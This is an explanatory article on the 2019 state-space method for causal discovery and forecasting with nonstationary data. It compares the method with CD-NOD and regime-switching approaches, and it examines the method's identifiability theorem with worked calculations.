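# Causal discovery and forecasting with state-space models: the 2019 paper by Biwei Huang, Kun Zhang, Mingming Gong and Clark Glymour

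## What problem does the paper address, and how does it differ from CD-NOD?

Causal discovery means trying to work out which variables affect which others from observational data. Most methods assume that the causal relations stay the same while the data are collected, but in many fields they change. For example, the effect of inflation on unemployment may depend on economic policy at the time, and connections between brain regions change with task and attention. Data are called nonstationary when the process that generates them changes over time in this way.

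*Causal Discovery and Forecasting in Nonstationary Environments with State-Space Models* (2019), by Biwei Huang, Kun Zhang, Mingming Gong and Clark Glymour, proposes a method for nonstationary data and was presented as a talk at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) that June. All four belonged to the philosophy department of Carnegie Mellon University, and Gong also had a post in biomedical informatics at the University of Pittsburgh. The department had a background in this subject through Glymour, who had co-written *Causation, Prediction, and Search* (1993), a standard book on how to recover part of a causal structure from the pattern of statistical independences among variables.

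Huang and colleagues use the US economy as their real-world example, with quarterly figures for gross domestic product (GDP), inflation, economic growth and unemployment from 1965 to 2017. An economist might want to know which of these variables affect which others, and to predict inflation. The paper uses one model for both tasks. They claim that changes in the causal relations over time help to reveal which variable causes which, and that knowing the causal structure improves forecasts. To their knowledge, they were the first to combine the two tasks for nonstationary data.

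### Causal graphs and coarse data

A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects. If GDP and inflation both directly affect unemployment, each has an arrow pointing to it. The mechanism that produces unemployment from those direct causes and from unmeasured random influences (noise) is its causal module. In probability terms, the module is P(unemployment given GDP and inflation). The joint distribution of the data is the product of all the variables' modules, so if that distribution changes over time, at least one module must have changed.

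We can often tell the direction of a causal arrow from time order, but not when the cause and effect fall within the same time step. Suppose inflation jumps in January and firms lay off staff in February as a result. In monthly data, the layoffs come one step after the jump in inflation, so they cannot have caused it. In quarterly data, both events fall within a single time step, which makes the layoffs an "instantaneous" effect even though they happened a month later.

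*The Granularity Paradox* (2026) cites a 1976 result by Tiao and Wei showing that coarse data can do more than hide the order of events. Aggregating a series can turn a one-way influence in fine-grained data into an apparent feedback loop. *On the Three Demons in Causality in Finance* (2024) describes a more hopeful result for linear processes, from 2017 work by Gong and others. If each published figure averages enough raw data points, the aggregated series behaves almost like independent draws from a model with only instantaneous effects, and methods built for such effects can then recover the underlying lagged relations. Whether a quarter is long enough depends on how quickly those lagged effects occur. Real feedback within the quarter remains a problem either way, because Huang and colleagues assume that the instantaneous arrows never form a loop and leave instantaneous cycles to future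 work.

### Why fixed linear relations can leave the direction open

Suppose x₁ causes x₂ by the rule x₂ = x₁ + e₂, where x₁ and the noise e₂ are independent and Gaussian (bell-shaped), each with mean 0 and variance 1. Then x₂ has variance 2, and the covariance of x₁ and x₂ is 1.

A model with the causal direction reversed can produce the same distribution. In this model, x₂ has variance 2 and causes x₁ by the rule x₁ = 0.5x₂ + e, where e is independent Gaussian noise with variance 0.5. The variance of x₁ is then 0.25 × 2 + 0.5 = 1, and the covariance is 0.5 × 2 = 1. The means, variances and covariance match those of the first model. Since these completely determine a Gaussian distribution, we cannot tell the two models apart, however large the sample. The causal direction is therefore not identifiable, meaning that the distribution of the data, given the model's assumptions, does not determine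 it uniquely. Hyvärinen, Zhang and colleagues (2010), in *Estimation of a Structural Vector Autoregression Model Using Non-Gaussianity*, write of "serious identifiability problems" in models of this type.

One solution is to assume that the noise is non-Gaussian. Shimizu, Hoyer and colleagues (2006) took this approach in *A Linear Non-Gaussian Acyclic Model for Causal Discovery*, which introduced the model known as LiNGAM. It also assumes linear relations and no hidden common causes. Suppose x₁ and e₂ are uniform between −1 and 1, with x₂ = x₁ + e₂ as before. If we regress x₁ on x₂, which is the wrong direction, the residual depends on x₂. When x₂ is 2, its maximum, x₁ must be 1 and the residual must be 0, but when x₂ is 0, the residual can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. If we regress x₂ on x₁ instead, the residual is independent of x₁, as real noise should be.

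Drift makes this test unreliable. *Causal Discovery from Heterogeneous/Nonstationary Data with Independent Changes* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), a longer treatment of the subject, gives a simple example in which a cause acts on its effect with strength 0.3 in one data set and 0.7 in another, with uniform noise in both. If equal amounts of the two are pooled, the regression slope is about 0.5. The residuals then contain −0.2 times the cause in one half of the data and +0.2 times the cause in the other, so their spread grows with the size of the cause. The true direction therefore fails the independence test, although it would pass in either data set alone.

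Under Granger causality, the usual tool in economics since 1969, x Granger-causes y if past values of x improve a forecast of y that already uses y's own past. The standard form covers only lagged effects, so it cannot capture effects that begin and end within a quarter. It also treats causal strengths and noise variances as fixed, so changes in causal strength can mislead it. If x pushes y up for half the sample and down equally hard for the other half, a single fixed coefficient averages out to about zero and the test may miss the effect. Hyvärinen and colleagues had added instantaneous effects and used non-Gaussian noise to find their direction, but they kept the coefficients fixed. Fitting a separate model in each short window of time would let the coefficients change, but it leaves few data points per window and requires many statistical tests.

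### Independent change

Huang and colleagues treat the drift as evidence about causal direction. They start from an older idea that if cause and effect share no hidden common cause, P(cause) and P(effect given cause) describe separate mechanisms, so a change in one should carry no information about a change in the other. If the same distribution is factored the wrong way, into P(effect) and P(cause given effect), the two parts generally change together, because each depends on both mechanisms.

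The table takes the Gaussian pair from above, assumes that x₁ causes x₂, and shows what happens to each description when a single thing changes.

| What changes | Variance of x₁ | Coefficient, x₁ to x₂ | Noise variance of x₂ | Variance of x₂ | Reverse coefficient | Reverse noise variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Coefficient rises to 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
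| Variance of x₁ rises to 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Each change alters one number in the causal description (columns two to four) but all three in the reverse description. If x₂ caused x₁, two separate mechanisms would have to keep shifting in step by coincidence. The two directions still fit equally well at any single moment, so only comparing across time can distinguish them. Huang and colleagues liken drift to a series of soft interventions, made by nature rather than by an experimenter, that change a mechanism but leave the variable subject to its causes.

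The principle is a postulate, and it can fail. For example, a new monetary policy might change both how prices form and how employers respond to prices. The two real mechanisms would then change together, and the asymmetry would shrink or disappear.

Zhang has continued to build on the idea. In the abstract of an April 2024 seminar, *Causal Representation Learning*, Zhang (2024) derives two properties from the modularity of causal systems: minimal changes (few parts change at once) and independent changes. By then the work had the more ambitious goal of recovering causal variables that nobody observes directly, such as those behind the pixels of an image.

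### How CD-NOD works

Huang, Zhang and Glymour had used independent change in an earlier method, CD-NOD, which Zhang, Huang and colleagues introduced in *Causal Discovery from Nonstationary/Heterogeneous Data* in 2017. CD-NOD assumes no particular form for the causal relations.

1. Add time to the data as an extra variable, C, and draw a line between every pair of variables, C included. Time is not a real cause here. It is a surrogate, standing in for whatever unmeasured quantities make the modules drift.
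2. For each variable, test whether it is independent of C, either outright or once some set of the other variables is held fixed. If so, erase its line to C. The variables that keep a line to C are those whose modules change.
3. For each pair of variables, test whether they are independent given some set of the others, with C allowed in that set. If so, erase the line between them. What remains is the causal graph without arrowheads.
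4. Orient the lines that touch a variable with a changing module.

To see how the orientation step works, suppose a line joins inflation and unemployment, and only unemployment has a line to C. If inflation is independent of time without holding unemployment fixed, then inflation is the cause, because its distribution stayed the same while unemployment's response to it drifted. If inflation becomes independent of time only when unemployment is held fixed, then the drift reached inflation through unemployment, so unemployment is the cause.

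When both variables are connected to C, both of their mechanisms change, and the algorithm infers the causal direction by checking how independent the changes are. It estimates how strongly the changes in P(inflation) depend on the changes in P(unemployment given inflation), does the same for P(unemployment) and P(inflation given unemployment), and picks the direction with the weaker dependence. The 2017 version estimated these changing distributions in sliding windows, but the longer 2020 paper by Huang and colleagues in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* does not use windows.

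Step 3 also removes a kind of error that drift causes in older methods. Suppose four variables form a chain with links only between neighbours, and a hidden drifting factor acts on the second and fourth. A search that ignores time will add false links from the fourth variable to the first and second. Both disappear once the search can hold C fixed. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues with six variables, three of which drifted under the same sine wave, their method removed three false links that an ordinary search had drawn. One arrow in that graph required the comparison of independent changes, and they got it right in 93.2% of cases. On brain scans of a resting person, they cut the false-positive rate from 62.9% to 17.1%, counting any link without an anatomical connection as false. Nobody knows the true graph for those scans, so we can't tell how many real links the method missed.

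### What the state-space method gives up, and what it gains

Two years later the state-space paper contained two complaints about CD-NOD. Both concern kernels, the functions that CD-NOD uses to score how similar two data points are. Kernel tests compare every point with every other, and their cost grows with the cube of the sample size. Going from 500 time points to 2,000 multiplies the work of each test by 64. One iteration of the state-space fitting procedure, by contrast, has a cost proportional to the length of the series, so the same step multiplies the work by four. (It does grow with the cube of the number of variables, and the total depends on how many iterations the fit needs.)

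The other complaint is that results depend heavily on the kernel width, which is hard to choose. Applied to time, the width sets how far apart two quarters can be and still count as similar. A width that is too large hides fast drift, while one that is too small leaves few points for each estimate. The longer CD-NOD account partly answers this complaint with a way to learn several of the widths from the data, though it still sets others by rule of thumb. It does not resolve the complaint about computation, since it still reports cubic running time for both the independence tests and the direction measure.

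The state-space method trades generality for speed. It assumes that every causal relation is linear at each moment, with a coefficient that may change from one time step to the next, whereas CD-NOD can handle nonlinear relations of any form. In their longer account of CD-NOD, Huang and colleagues list their own state-space method among those whose linearity limits their use on complex problems.

The state-space model also assumes that each coefficient and each noise variance changes independently of the rest, and this restriction may be the more serious one for macroeconomic data. CD-NOD allows one hidden factor to drive changes in several modules, as long as that factor is a smooth function of time. It can still find the links between variables, though it may have to leave some arrows undirected. Huang and colleagues themselves name economic policy as a common factor that may influence the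 relations between macroeconomic variables, and it is hard to see why a change of policy would alter only one of those relations at a time.

In return, the new method estimates every coefficient over time, such as how strongly inflation acted on unemployment in each quarter, and fits a rule for how it evolves. Applying the rule to the latest estimate gives a distribution for the coefficient in the next quarter, which can be used directly in a forecast. The longer version of CD-NOD can also trace drift, by compressing the changes in a module into a curve. For several US stocks, those curves shifted around July 2007 and again around May 2008, as the financial crisis developed. Such a curve helps to date past changes, but CD-NOD provides no rule for predicting its next value.

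## How does the model represent causal relations that change?

The model has two sets of equations. One describes how the variables affect each other within a time step. The other describes how the strengths of those effects, and the amount of noise, change from one step to the next.

### The equations

Write xᵢ(t) for the value of variable i at time t. Each variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes, plus noise:

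xᵢ(t) = Σⱼ bᵢⱼ(t) xⱼ(t) + eᵢ(t)

The sum runs over the direct causes of variable i. The causal coefficient bᵢⱼ(t) measures how strongly variable j affects variable i at time t, and the noise eᵢ(t) has mean 0 and variance σᵢ²(t). Huang and colleagues use Gaussian noise mainly to show that drift can reveal causal direction even where fixed linear relations cannot. They also allow other distributions.

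Each coefficient then follows an autoregressive process, which means that its current value depends on its own past values plus a random shock. With one past value, the equation is

bᵢⱼ(t) = α₀ + α₁ bᵢⱼ(t−1) + ε(t)

where the shock ε(t) has mean 0 and variance w. Every coefficient has its own α₀, α₁ and w. Suppose α₀ is 0.1 and α₁ is 0.9 for the effect of inflation on unemployment. If the coefficient is 1.5 this quarter, its expected value next quarter is 0.1 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.45, and the shock moves it up or down from there.

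The noise variances drift in the same way, except that the model works with their logarithms, hᵢ(t) = log σᵢ²(t):

hᵢ(t) = β₀ + β₁ hᵢ(t−1) + η(t)

The model describes the logarithm of the variance, which can take any value, so the shocks η(t) can never make the variance negative.

To include lagged effects, Huang and colleagues add a term c(t) xₖ(t−s) for each variable k that acts after s time steps. Each lagged coefficient c(t) follows its own autoregressive equation. The model can then represent an effect of last quarter's inflation on this quarter's unemployment, and the strength of that effect can also change over time.

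### Linear in the data, nonlinear in what is hidden

The coefficients and log variances are the hidden quantities of a state-space model. In the simplest models of this kind, the data are hidden quantities multiplied by known numbers, plus noise, and a set of exact formulas called the Kalman filter recovers the hidden values. Those formulas do not work here. Take a chain in which x₁ affects x₂ and x₂ affects x₃. Substituting one equation into the next gives

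x₃ = b₃₂(b₂₁e₁ + e₂) + e₃

This contains the product of two hidden coefficients, and the variance of each noise term is the exponential of another hidden quantity. The model is therefore linear in the observed variables but nonlinear in the hidden ones.

Much of the difficulty in estimating the model comes from not knowing the causal order. If we knew the order and the noise variances were constant, we could regress each variable on its known causes and use the Kalman filter alone to estimate the drifting coefficients.

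### What may change and what may not

An arrow may vanish for a while and come back, but the graph of all instantaneous arrows that ever exist must contain no loops. If inflation affects unemployment within the quarter in 1970, unemployment cannot affect inflation within the quarter in 2010. The same applies to longer loops, such as x₁ → x₂ in one decade, x₂ → x₃ in the next and x₃ → x₁ in a third. Lagged arrows are exempt because they always point forward in time, so unemployment in one quarter can affect inflation in the next.

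The model also assumes that the noise terms of different variables are uncorrelated, which rules out hidden common causes. An oil shock that raises inflation and lowers GDP in the same quarter would violate this assumption unless the oil price were one of the variables.

The autoregressive equations are hard to reconcile with the idea that causal arrows can vanish. Each step adds a continuous random shock to a coefficient, so the coefficient can cross zero but has no chance of staying exactly there. An effect in the model can therefore fade to almost nothing or change sign, but it can't disappear completely for ten years.

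### Drift around a fixed mean

The identifiability theorem requires α₁ to lie strictly between −1 and 1. This has a consequence that Huang and colleagues leave implicit. Under this condition, a coefficient has a long-run mean μ = α₀/(1 − α₁), and subtracting μ from both sides of its equation gives

b(t) − μ = α₁(b(t−1) − μ) + ε(t)

Each step multiplies the gap between the coefficient and its mean by α₁ before adding the next shock, so the coefficient keeps returning to the mean. Its variance settles at w/(1 − α₁²). With α₀ = 0.1, α₁ = 0.9 and w = 0.019, the mean is 1 and the variance is 0.1.

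Suppose x₁ causes x₂ with this coefficient, and x₁ and the noise in x₂ each have a variance of 1. For a given value of b(t), the variance of x₂ is b(t)² + 1, which is 3.25 when the coefficient is 1.5 and 1.25 when it is 0.5. But if we average over all the paths the coefficient could have taken, the variance is 1² + 0.1 + 1 = 2.1 at every time step.

The same holds for the whole distribution of the data. The formula that turns coefficients and noise into data never changes, and their joint distribution doesn't change either if the coefficients start from their long-run distribution. So the data are stationary overall, although they are nonstationary given the path the coefficients took. The proof of the theorem relies on this because it uses the coefficients' constant long-run moments.

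The theorem therefore does not cover permanent breaks. Suppose a central bank adopts a new policy and keeps it, and the effect of inflation on unemployment permanently shifts to a new level. Under the model, this shift is a deviation that will fade. With α₁ = 0.9, half of it should be gone in about seven quarters. The theorem also excludes coefficients that follow a random walk (α₁ = 1) or a steady trend.

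Huang and colleagues simulated weights as high as 0.998, at which a deviation takes about 346 time steps to halve. In a sample of 500 steps, such a slow decay would be hard to tell from a permanent change. The fitting formulas don't require α₁ to be below 1, so the method can follow a break in practice, but the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover that case.

Trends in the observed variables are a separate problem. Without lagged effects, every variable in the model has mean zero and is uncorrelated with its own past. Only its variance and its relations to other variables can depend on their past values. The level of GDP grows over time, and standardising it, as Huang and colleagues did, does not remove the trend. *DCD* (2026) takes nearly the opposite approach. It holds the causal mechanisms fixed, attributes the nonstationarity to trends and seasonal patterns, and separates these out before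 looking for causes.

Adding lagged effects also weakens the argument for overall stationarity. If x(t) = c(t) x(t−1) + e(t) and c(t) stays close to 1.2, the coefficient keeps returning to its mean while x(t) grows without bound. The corollary that extends the theorem to lagged effects does not include the further condition on the size of the lagged coefficients needed to rule this out.

### Fitting the model

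To fit the model, we must estimate both the hidden paths and the parameters that govern them, such as α₀, α₁ and w. Each would be easy to estimate if we knew the other. Expectation maximisation (EM), a standard method for this problem, starts with a guess at the parameters, infers the hidden paths, re-estimates the parameters from those paths, and repeats the last two steps.

Here the inference step has no exact solution, so Huang and colleagues sample possible paths. They use a conditional particle filter with ancestor sampling, where a "particle" is one guess at all the hidden values. They run 15 particles at once:

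1. Choose a reference path for the hidden values, normally one from the previous iteration. One particle will follow it throughout.
2. At each time step, give each of the other 14 particles an ancestor from the step before. Particles with higher weights are more likely to become ancestors.
3. Move each of the 14 forward from its ancestor with the autoregressive equations, including random shocks.
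4. Set the 15th particle to the reference value. Choose an ancestor for it as well, favouring particles that have high weights and could plausibly have moved to that value. This joins new histories to the reference path, so that the samples don't keep repeating it.
5. Weight every particle by how probable it makes the data observed at that time step.

After the last time step, there are 15 weighted paths, which is few given that a model with five variables has 25 hidden values at each step (20 possible coefficients and five log variances). The stochastic approximation version of EM (SAEM) compensates by reusing old samples. At iteration k, it gives weight λₖ to the new samples and 1 − λₖ to the accumulated result of earlier iterations, and λₖ shrinks as k grows. If λₖ = 1/k, for example, the result is a running average. Under suitable conditions, SAEM converges without increasing the number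 of particles.

Each iteration takes on the order of m³ × M × T operations, for m variables, M particles and T time steps. Doubling the number of variables also roughly quadruples the number of hidden coefficients, so 15 particles may no longer be enough.

An optional penalty pushes weak coefficients towards zero. Huang and colleagues use the smoothly clipped absolute deviation (SCAD) penalty, which grows in proportion to a small coefficient but levels off for a large one, so strong effects keep their size. The lasso, a common alternative, shrinks large coefficients along with small ones. They also apply SCAD to changes in the coefficients between consecutive steps, which favours smooth paths.

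Finally, Huang and colleagues decide which arrows exist by computing the mean and variance of each estimated coefficient over time. They delete an arrow if both are below 0.05. The variance check keeps arrows whose effects change sign and average about zero. But the printed rule doesn't take the absolute value of the mean. A coefficient that stayed close to −0.5 would have a mean below 0.05 and a small variance, so the rule would delete a strong effect. This may be only a slip in the text, since they report an arrow from inflation to GDP that they interpret as a negative effect. However, the printed rule would also keep that arrow if its strength varied enough.

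The fit estimates coefficients in both directions for every pair of variables, and no step in the published procedure ensures that the final graph has no loops. It will have none only if the threshold removes at least one arrow from each loop. Researchers who already know some of the arrows can build them into the fit.

### Switching between regimes instead

Many later methods use regimes instead of continuous drift. A regime is a period in which the causal relations stay fixed. The relations change abruptly between regimes, and an earlier regime may return.

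Balsells-Rodas, Sumba and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Discovery from Conditionally Stationary Time Series*, give each variable a hidden state, with a few possible values, that determines which other variables it affects at the next time step, and how. Their method, SDCI, develops a proposal by Balsells Rodas, Tu and Kjellström (2021), in *Causal Discovery from Conditionally Stationary Time-Series*. It allows nonlinear effects, and the states can depend on the data. In one test, particles in a box change state when they hit a wall. In the 2019 model, the coefficients evolve regardless of what the variables do, so high inflation, for example, cannot itself alter the effect of inflation on unemployment. But SDCI excludes instantaneous effects, which Huang and colleagues looked for in quarterly data.

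A simulation of gene regulation by Balsells-Rodas and colleagues also suggests why sharp switching can fit poorly. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of true arrows that a method finds with the share of its reported arrows that are true (1 is perfect). SDCI scored 0.347 when it inferred the genes' states from the data, but only 0.182 when they gave it the true on/off states. They attribute the gap to the fact that genes usually switch off gradually.

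Mameche, Cornanguer and colleagues (2025), in *SPACETIME*, estimate when the regimes change and fit a flexible nonlinear relation within each. Their method includes instantaneous effects and can combine many data sets, such as daily records from 307 European river catchments. Like the 2019 model, it keeps the direction of every arrow fixed. Each regime must last a minimum time, which they set to 30 steps in their experiments. In quarterly data that is seven and a half years, so the US series from 1965 to 2017 could contain at most seven regimes.

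Zan, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Stationarity in Time Series*, give each regime its own graph, so an instantaneous arrow can reverse between regimes. Their method, RCBNB-MB, alternates between finding a graph for each regime and moving each time point to the regime that predicts it best. In simulations with six variables, 600 time points and two regimes, it put about eight time points in the wrong regime and had an F1 score of 0.67 for instantaneous arrows. The user has to supply the number of regimes, and the procedure is not guaranteed to converge to the right answer.

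| | 2019 model | SDCI | SpaceTime | RCBNB-MB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How relations change | Continuous drift | Each variable switches state | Jumps at estimated dates | Jumps between regimes |
| Instantaneous effects | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can an instantaneous arrow reverse? | No | Not applicable | No | Yes |
| Nonlinear effects | No | Yes | Yes | In theory; tests were linear |
| Number of regimes or states | Not needed | Identifiable in theory, hard to choose in practice | Estimated | Supplied by the user |

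A method that finds a separate graph for each regime cannot use drift to determine the direction of an instantaneous arrow, because nothing changes within a regime. Zan and colleagues instead need non-Gaussian noise or suitable nonlinear relations, and their simulations used uniform noise. Hulsman, Balsells-Rodas and Magliacane (2026), in *Identifiable Markov Switching Models with Instantaneous Effects and Exponential Families*, prove that the regimes themselves can be identifiable with instantaneous effects and Gaussian noise. They then apply a standard causal discovery method to each regime, which may leave some arrows undirected.

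When each regime describes the whole graph, the number of regimes can also grow quickly if relations change independently. Rabel and Runge (2026), in *Context-Specific Causal Graph Discovery with Unobserved Contexts*, point out that if k links switch on and off separately, up to 2ᵏ combinations are possible. Ten such links could produce 1,024 regimes, most with very little data, whereas the 2019 model would need only ten coefficient paths.

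## Why can changing causal strengths reveal direction?

When two variables have a fixed linear relation and Gaussian noise, both causal directions fit equally well. Huang and colleagues prove that a drifting coefficient can break the tie. Under their Theorem 1, the causal graph and all the model's parameters are identifiable if four conditions hold:

- The instantaneous arrows form no loops.
- Every causal coefficient changes over time and follows b(t) = α₀ + α₁b(t−1) + ε(t), with α₀ and α₁ both strictly between −1 and 1.
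- The noise in each variable has mean zero and a fixed distribution.
- The series is long enough. The theorem concerns what unlimited data would reveal, so it gives no minimum number of time points.

The theorem requires neither Gaussian noise nor faithfulness, a common assumption in causal discovery that variables are never independent just because effects happen to cancel out.

### Finding the root variable

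The proof first looks for a root variable, which is one with no cause among the observed variables. It uses the quantity

S(p) = E[x(t)² x(t+p)²]

To estimate S(p), we square the variable at each time step, multiply by its square p steps later, and average the products.

A root variable consists only of its own noise, so if that noise is independent across time, S(p) equals the square of the noise variance at every lag from 1 onwards. An effect, by contrast, varies widely when its coefficient is far from zero. Because the coefficient drifts gradually, the effect will probably vary widely at the next step too, so large squared values tend to follow large squared values. This tendency weakens as the lag grows.

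Suppose x₁ causes x₂, both noise variances are 1, and the coefficient follows b(t) = 0.9b(t−1) + ε(t), where the shock ε(t) is Gaussian with variance 0.19. The coefficient then has a long-run mean of 0 and a variance of 0.19/(1 − 0.81) = 1. For a given b(t), the variance of x₂ is b(t)² + 1, so for p of at least 1,

S(p) = E[(b(t)² + 1)(b(t+p)² + 1)] = 4 + 2(0.81ᵖ)

| Lag p | S(p) for x₁ | S(p) for x₂ |
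|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5.62 |
| 2 | 1 | 5.31 |
| 3 | 1 | 5.06 |
| 10 | 1 | 4.24 |
| Very large | 1 | 4 |

The two variables, x₁ and x₂, are uncorrelated because the coefficient is positive as often as it is negative. Of the two, only x₂ has squares that show the effect of a changing influence. If x₂ were the root, its squares would not show this effect.

### Adding the other variables

Once we know that x₁ comes first, finding the parameters is a regression problem. Huang and colleagues rely on Wall's 1987 result that the parameters of a regression with autoregressive coefficients are identifiable when the explanatory variables are known. In the example, the average of x₁(t)x₂(t) × x₁(t+p)x₂(t+p) is 0.9ᵖ. Its values at lags 1 and 2 are 0.9 and 0.81, which give a persistence of 0.9 and a coefficient variance of 1. The variance of x₂ is 2, so the remaining 1 is the variance of its noise.

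With more variables, the proof adds them in causal order. At each stage it asks whether the variables already placed can fully explain a candidate's S(p). Suppose x₂ in turn causes x₃, through a second coefficient that follows the same rule independently. Then S(p) for x₃ is

9 + 10(0.81ᵖ) + 4(0.6561ᵖ)

If x₃ were a direct effect of x₁ alone, the coefficient would need to average zero, because the two are uncorrelated, and S(p) would then contain only one decaying term. The formula for x₂ has one such term, as it should, but the formula for x₃ has two, so x₃ cannot come next.

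In the general version of this step, Huang and colleagues assume that the terms from causes not yet placed are never exactly proportional to the terms from those already placed. The theorem's statement leaves this assumption out. The restriction is mild, because exact proportionality would be a coincidence, but it means the proof covers typical parameter values rather than all of them.

### Where the proof falls short

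The checks below are original calculations, not findings from a published critique.

The supplement to the paper wrongly gives the difference between S(p) and S(0) as zero for a root variable, because its formula omits the noise's fourth moment. For Gaussian noise with variance 1, S(0), the average of x⁴, is 3 and S(1) is 1, so the root's value falls by 2. The difference would be zero only if the noise took just the values +σ and −σ, equally often. The main text compares successive lags instead, which avoids the problem from p = 2 onwards.

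That comparison can still give the wrong sign because the algebra treats every coefficient as having mean zero, while the theorem allows other means. For example, with α₀ = 0.9, α₁ = −0.5, a long-run coefficient variance of 1 and both noise variances still 1, S(p) for the effect rises from 5.35 at lag 1 to 6.05 at lag 2, but the proof requires it to fall. If the shocks are Gaussian, we can fix this by comparing only even lags, such as 2 and 4. The problem would not have affected the paper's simulations, which used only positive α₁.

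The theorem allows a coefficient with no persistence (α₁ = 0), but the test cannot find the direction in that case. S(p) for x₂ would be 4 at every lag from 1 onwards, as flat as it is for a root. The direction may still be identifiable, because x₂ still varies more when x₁ is large.

A constant coefficient also makes S(p) flat, and with only two variables and Gaussian noise, the direction is then unidentifiable. The theorem excludes this case by requiring *every* coefficient to drift. That requirement is demanding for real data, where some effects may be stable while others change.

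The formal statement's assumption about the noise is also too weak. It requires noise values to be uncorrelated over time, but their squares can still be correlated. Financial returns often behave this way, with calm and turbulent periods that each last a while. A root variable with such noise would have a falling S(p) and look like an effect. The proof requires noise that is independent over time, or at least has uncorrelated squares.

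Lagged effects cause a similar problem. Huang and colleagues extend Theorem 1 to lagged effects in a corollary. The corollary's proof takes the instantaneous causal order from Theorem 1, whose own proof covers only models without lags. For example, if a root variable has variance 1 and Gaussian noise, and depends on its own previous value with a fixed coefficient of 0.5, its S(p) falls from 1.5 at lag 1 to 1.125 at lag 2, so it fails the root test. The corollary may be true, but this proof does not establish it. Many economic series depend on their own past, so the gap matters for the paper's main application.

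Finally, S(p) would make a poor test in practice. In the example, the product x₂(t)²x₂(t+1)² has a standard deviation of about 37. Even if the products were independent, the standard error of S(1) with 500 time points would be about 1.65, as large as the fall from 5.62 to 4. Huang and colleagues use S(p) only in the proof and fit the full model to find the graph.

### When the noise variances change too

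The full model also lets noise variances drift, but Theorem 1 does not cover this case. Suppose a root variable's log variance has mean 0, variance 0.5 and persistence 0.9. Its S(p) is then 2.59 at lag 1 and 2.47 at lag 2, and falls towards 1.65, so the root looks like an effect. Huang and colleagues write that their experiments "strongly suggest" the model is still identifiable, but that they have no straightforward, concise proof.

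In *Causal Inference from Slowly Varying Nonstationary Processes*, Du and Xiang (2024) study a cause and an effect linked by a coefficient that changes over time. When the cause and the noise are independent Gaussian draws with fixed variances and the effect is purely instantaneous, a reverse model with fixed noise variance exists only if the coefficient's absolute value never changes. This result supports the central idea of the 2019 paper but doesn't require the coefficient to follow an autoregression, so it also covers a coefficient that shifts once and permanently. However, if the reverse model's noise variance may change freely, a reverse model always exists, which makes the direction hard to determine. When the cause and the noise both have variance 1 and the original coefficient is b, the reverse model has coefficient b/(b² + 1) and noise variance 1/(b² + 1).

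The 2019 model also requires the coefficients and noise variances to drift independently, each under its own autoregression. In the reverse model above, the coefficient and the noise variance both depend on b, so they don't drift independently. The coefficient also never exceeds 0.5 in size, whereas Gaussian shocks would eventually push it past any limit.

This suggests a short proof for the version of the model with Gaussian shocks and no lagged effects. It is again an original calculation. Suppose x₁ causes x₂ with coefficient b, and a reverse model with coefficient c produces exactly the same data. The coefficient b is independent of x₁, and the noise is symmetric around zero, so for every whole number k,

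E[x₂²ᵏ] ≥ E[b²ᵏ] × E[x₁²ᵏ]

The reverse model implies the same with the roles swapped:

E[x₁²ᵏ] ≥ E[c²ᵏ] × E[x₂²ᵏ]

Together, these require E[b²ᵏ] × E[c²ᵏ] to be at most 1 for every k. But b and c are Gaussian, so the product grows without limit as k increases, and no such reverse model can exist. Intuitively, multiplying a variable by a random coefficient makes extreme values more common, so the effect has heavier tails than its cause.

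The argument doesn't require constant noise variances or persistent coefficients. It also applies to each arrow in a larger graph without loops, because every effect has heavier tails than each of its direct causes. However, it requires coefficients that can take any value, and it does not extend to lagged effects, which can make the high moments infinite. It also assumes unlimited data. A few thousand time points are too few to estimate those moments well, so the argument doesn't show how often a fitted model will get the direction right.

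### Using changing volatility instead

Economists including Roberto Rigobon and Daniel Lewis have developed a related approach called identification through heteroskedasticity (changing variance). In its basic form, the noise variances change while the causal coefficients stay fixed. When the variance of x₁ rose in the earlier Gaussian example, the coefficient stayed constant only in the causal direction. This reasoning fails if the true coefficient may also change.

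The model in Camehl and Woźniak (2025), *Time-Varying Identification of Structural Vector Autoregressions*, comes closer to the full 2019 model. Its noise variances can change at every time step, while its instantaneous coefficients switch between regimes. Camehl and Woźniak use the changes in variance within each regime to identify that regime's coefficients, so the coefficients must stay fixed long enough to estimate them.

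Camehl and Woźniak's application also bears on whether economic data meet the conditions of Theorem 1. They studied six US series from January 1960 to September 2024, including inflation, industrial production and interest rates. They found strong evidence for different patterns of instantaneous relations in two regimes, one dominant before 2000 and the other mostly after it. They also found that the variance of the monetary policy shock, the unexplained part of interest-rate policy, changed within both regimes. If US macroeconomic data do have both kinds of change, Theorem 1 does not cover them.

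Rathod, Belsare and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Causal Identification with Temporal Heterogeneity*, build on a 2025 result by Montagna and combine variance changes between environments with changes over time. They show that changes over time can compensate when environments differ too little. If the changes at each time step provide r independent pieces of information about d variables, methods based on variances and covariances need at least d/r steps, rounded up. With ten variables and r = 3, they need at least four steps. But Rathod and colleagues assume that the causal coefficients are the same in every environment, so their result does not cover the full 2019 model either.

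They also calculate how heavy-tailed noise affects the number of observations required. For noise from a Student's t-distribution with ν degrees of freedom, where lower values mean more extreme observations, this number is proportional to 1 + 3/(ν − 4). At ν = 5, it is four times the number required for Gaussian noise. The comparison is relevant to drifting coefficients because they also give an effect heavy tails.

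Other researchers model changing causal strengths without using the changes to find direction. Wang and Song (2025), in *Dynamic Causal Structure Discovery and Causal Effect Estimation*, let instantaneous and lagged effects change over time, but their identifiability theorem requires either non-Gaussian noise or independent, identically distributed Gaussian noise. *Learning Temporal Causal Structure via Smooth Differentiable Optimization* (2026) lists similar conditions as the common choices for models with fixed coefficients, namely non-Gaussian noise or Gaussian noise with the same variance for every variable.

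Assuming equal noise variances would identify the causal direction in the fixed Gaussian example, because the two variances are equal only in the true direction. But whether this assumption holds depends on the units, since measuring x₂ on a different scale changes its noise variance. Standardising the data, as Huang and colleagues did with the US series, also changes it. An argument based on changing coefficients avoids this problem, because rescaling a variable cannot make a changing coefficient constant.

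### How well did the method recover graphs?

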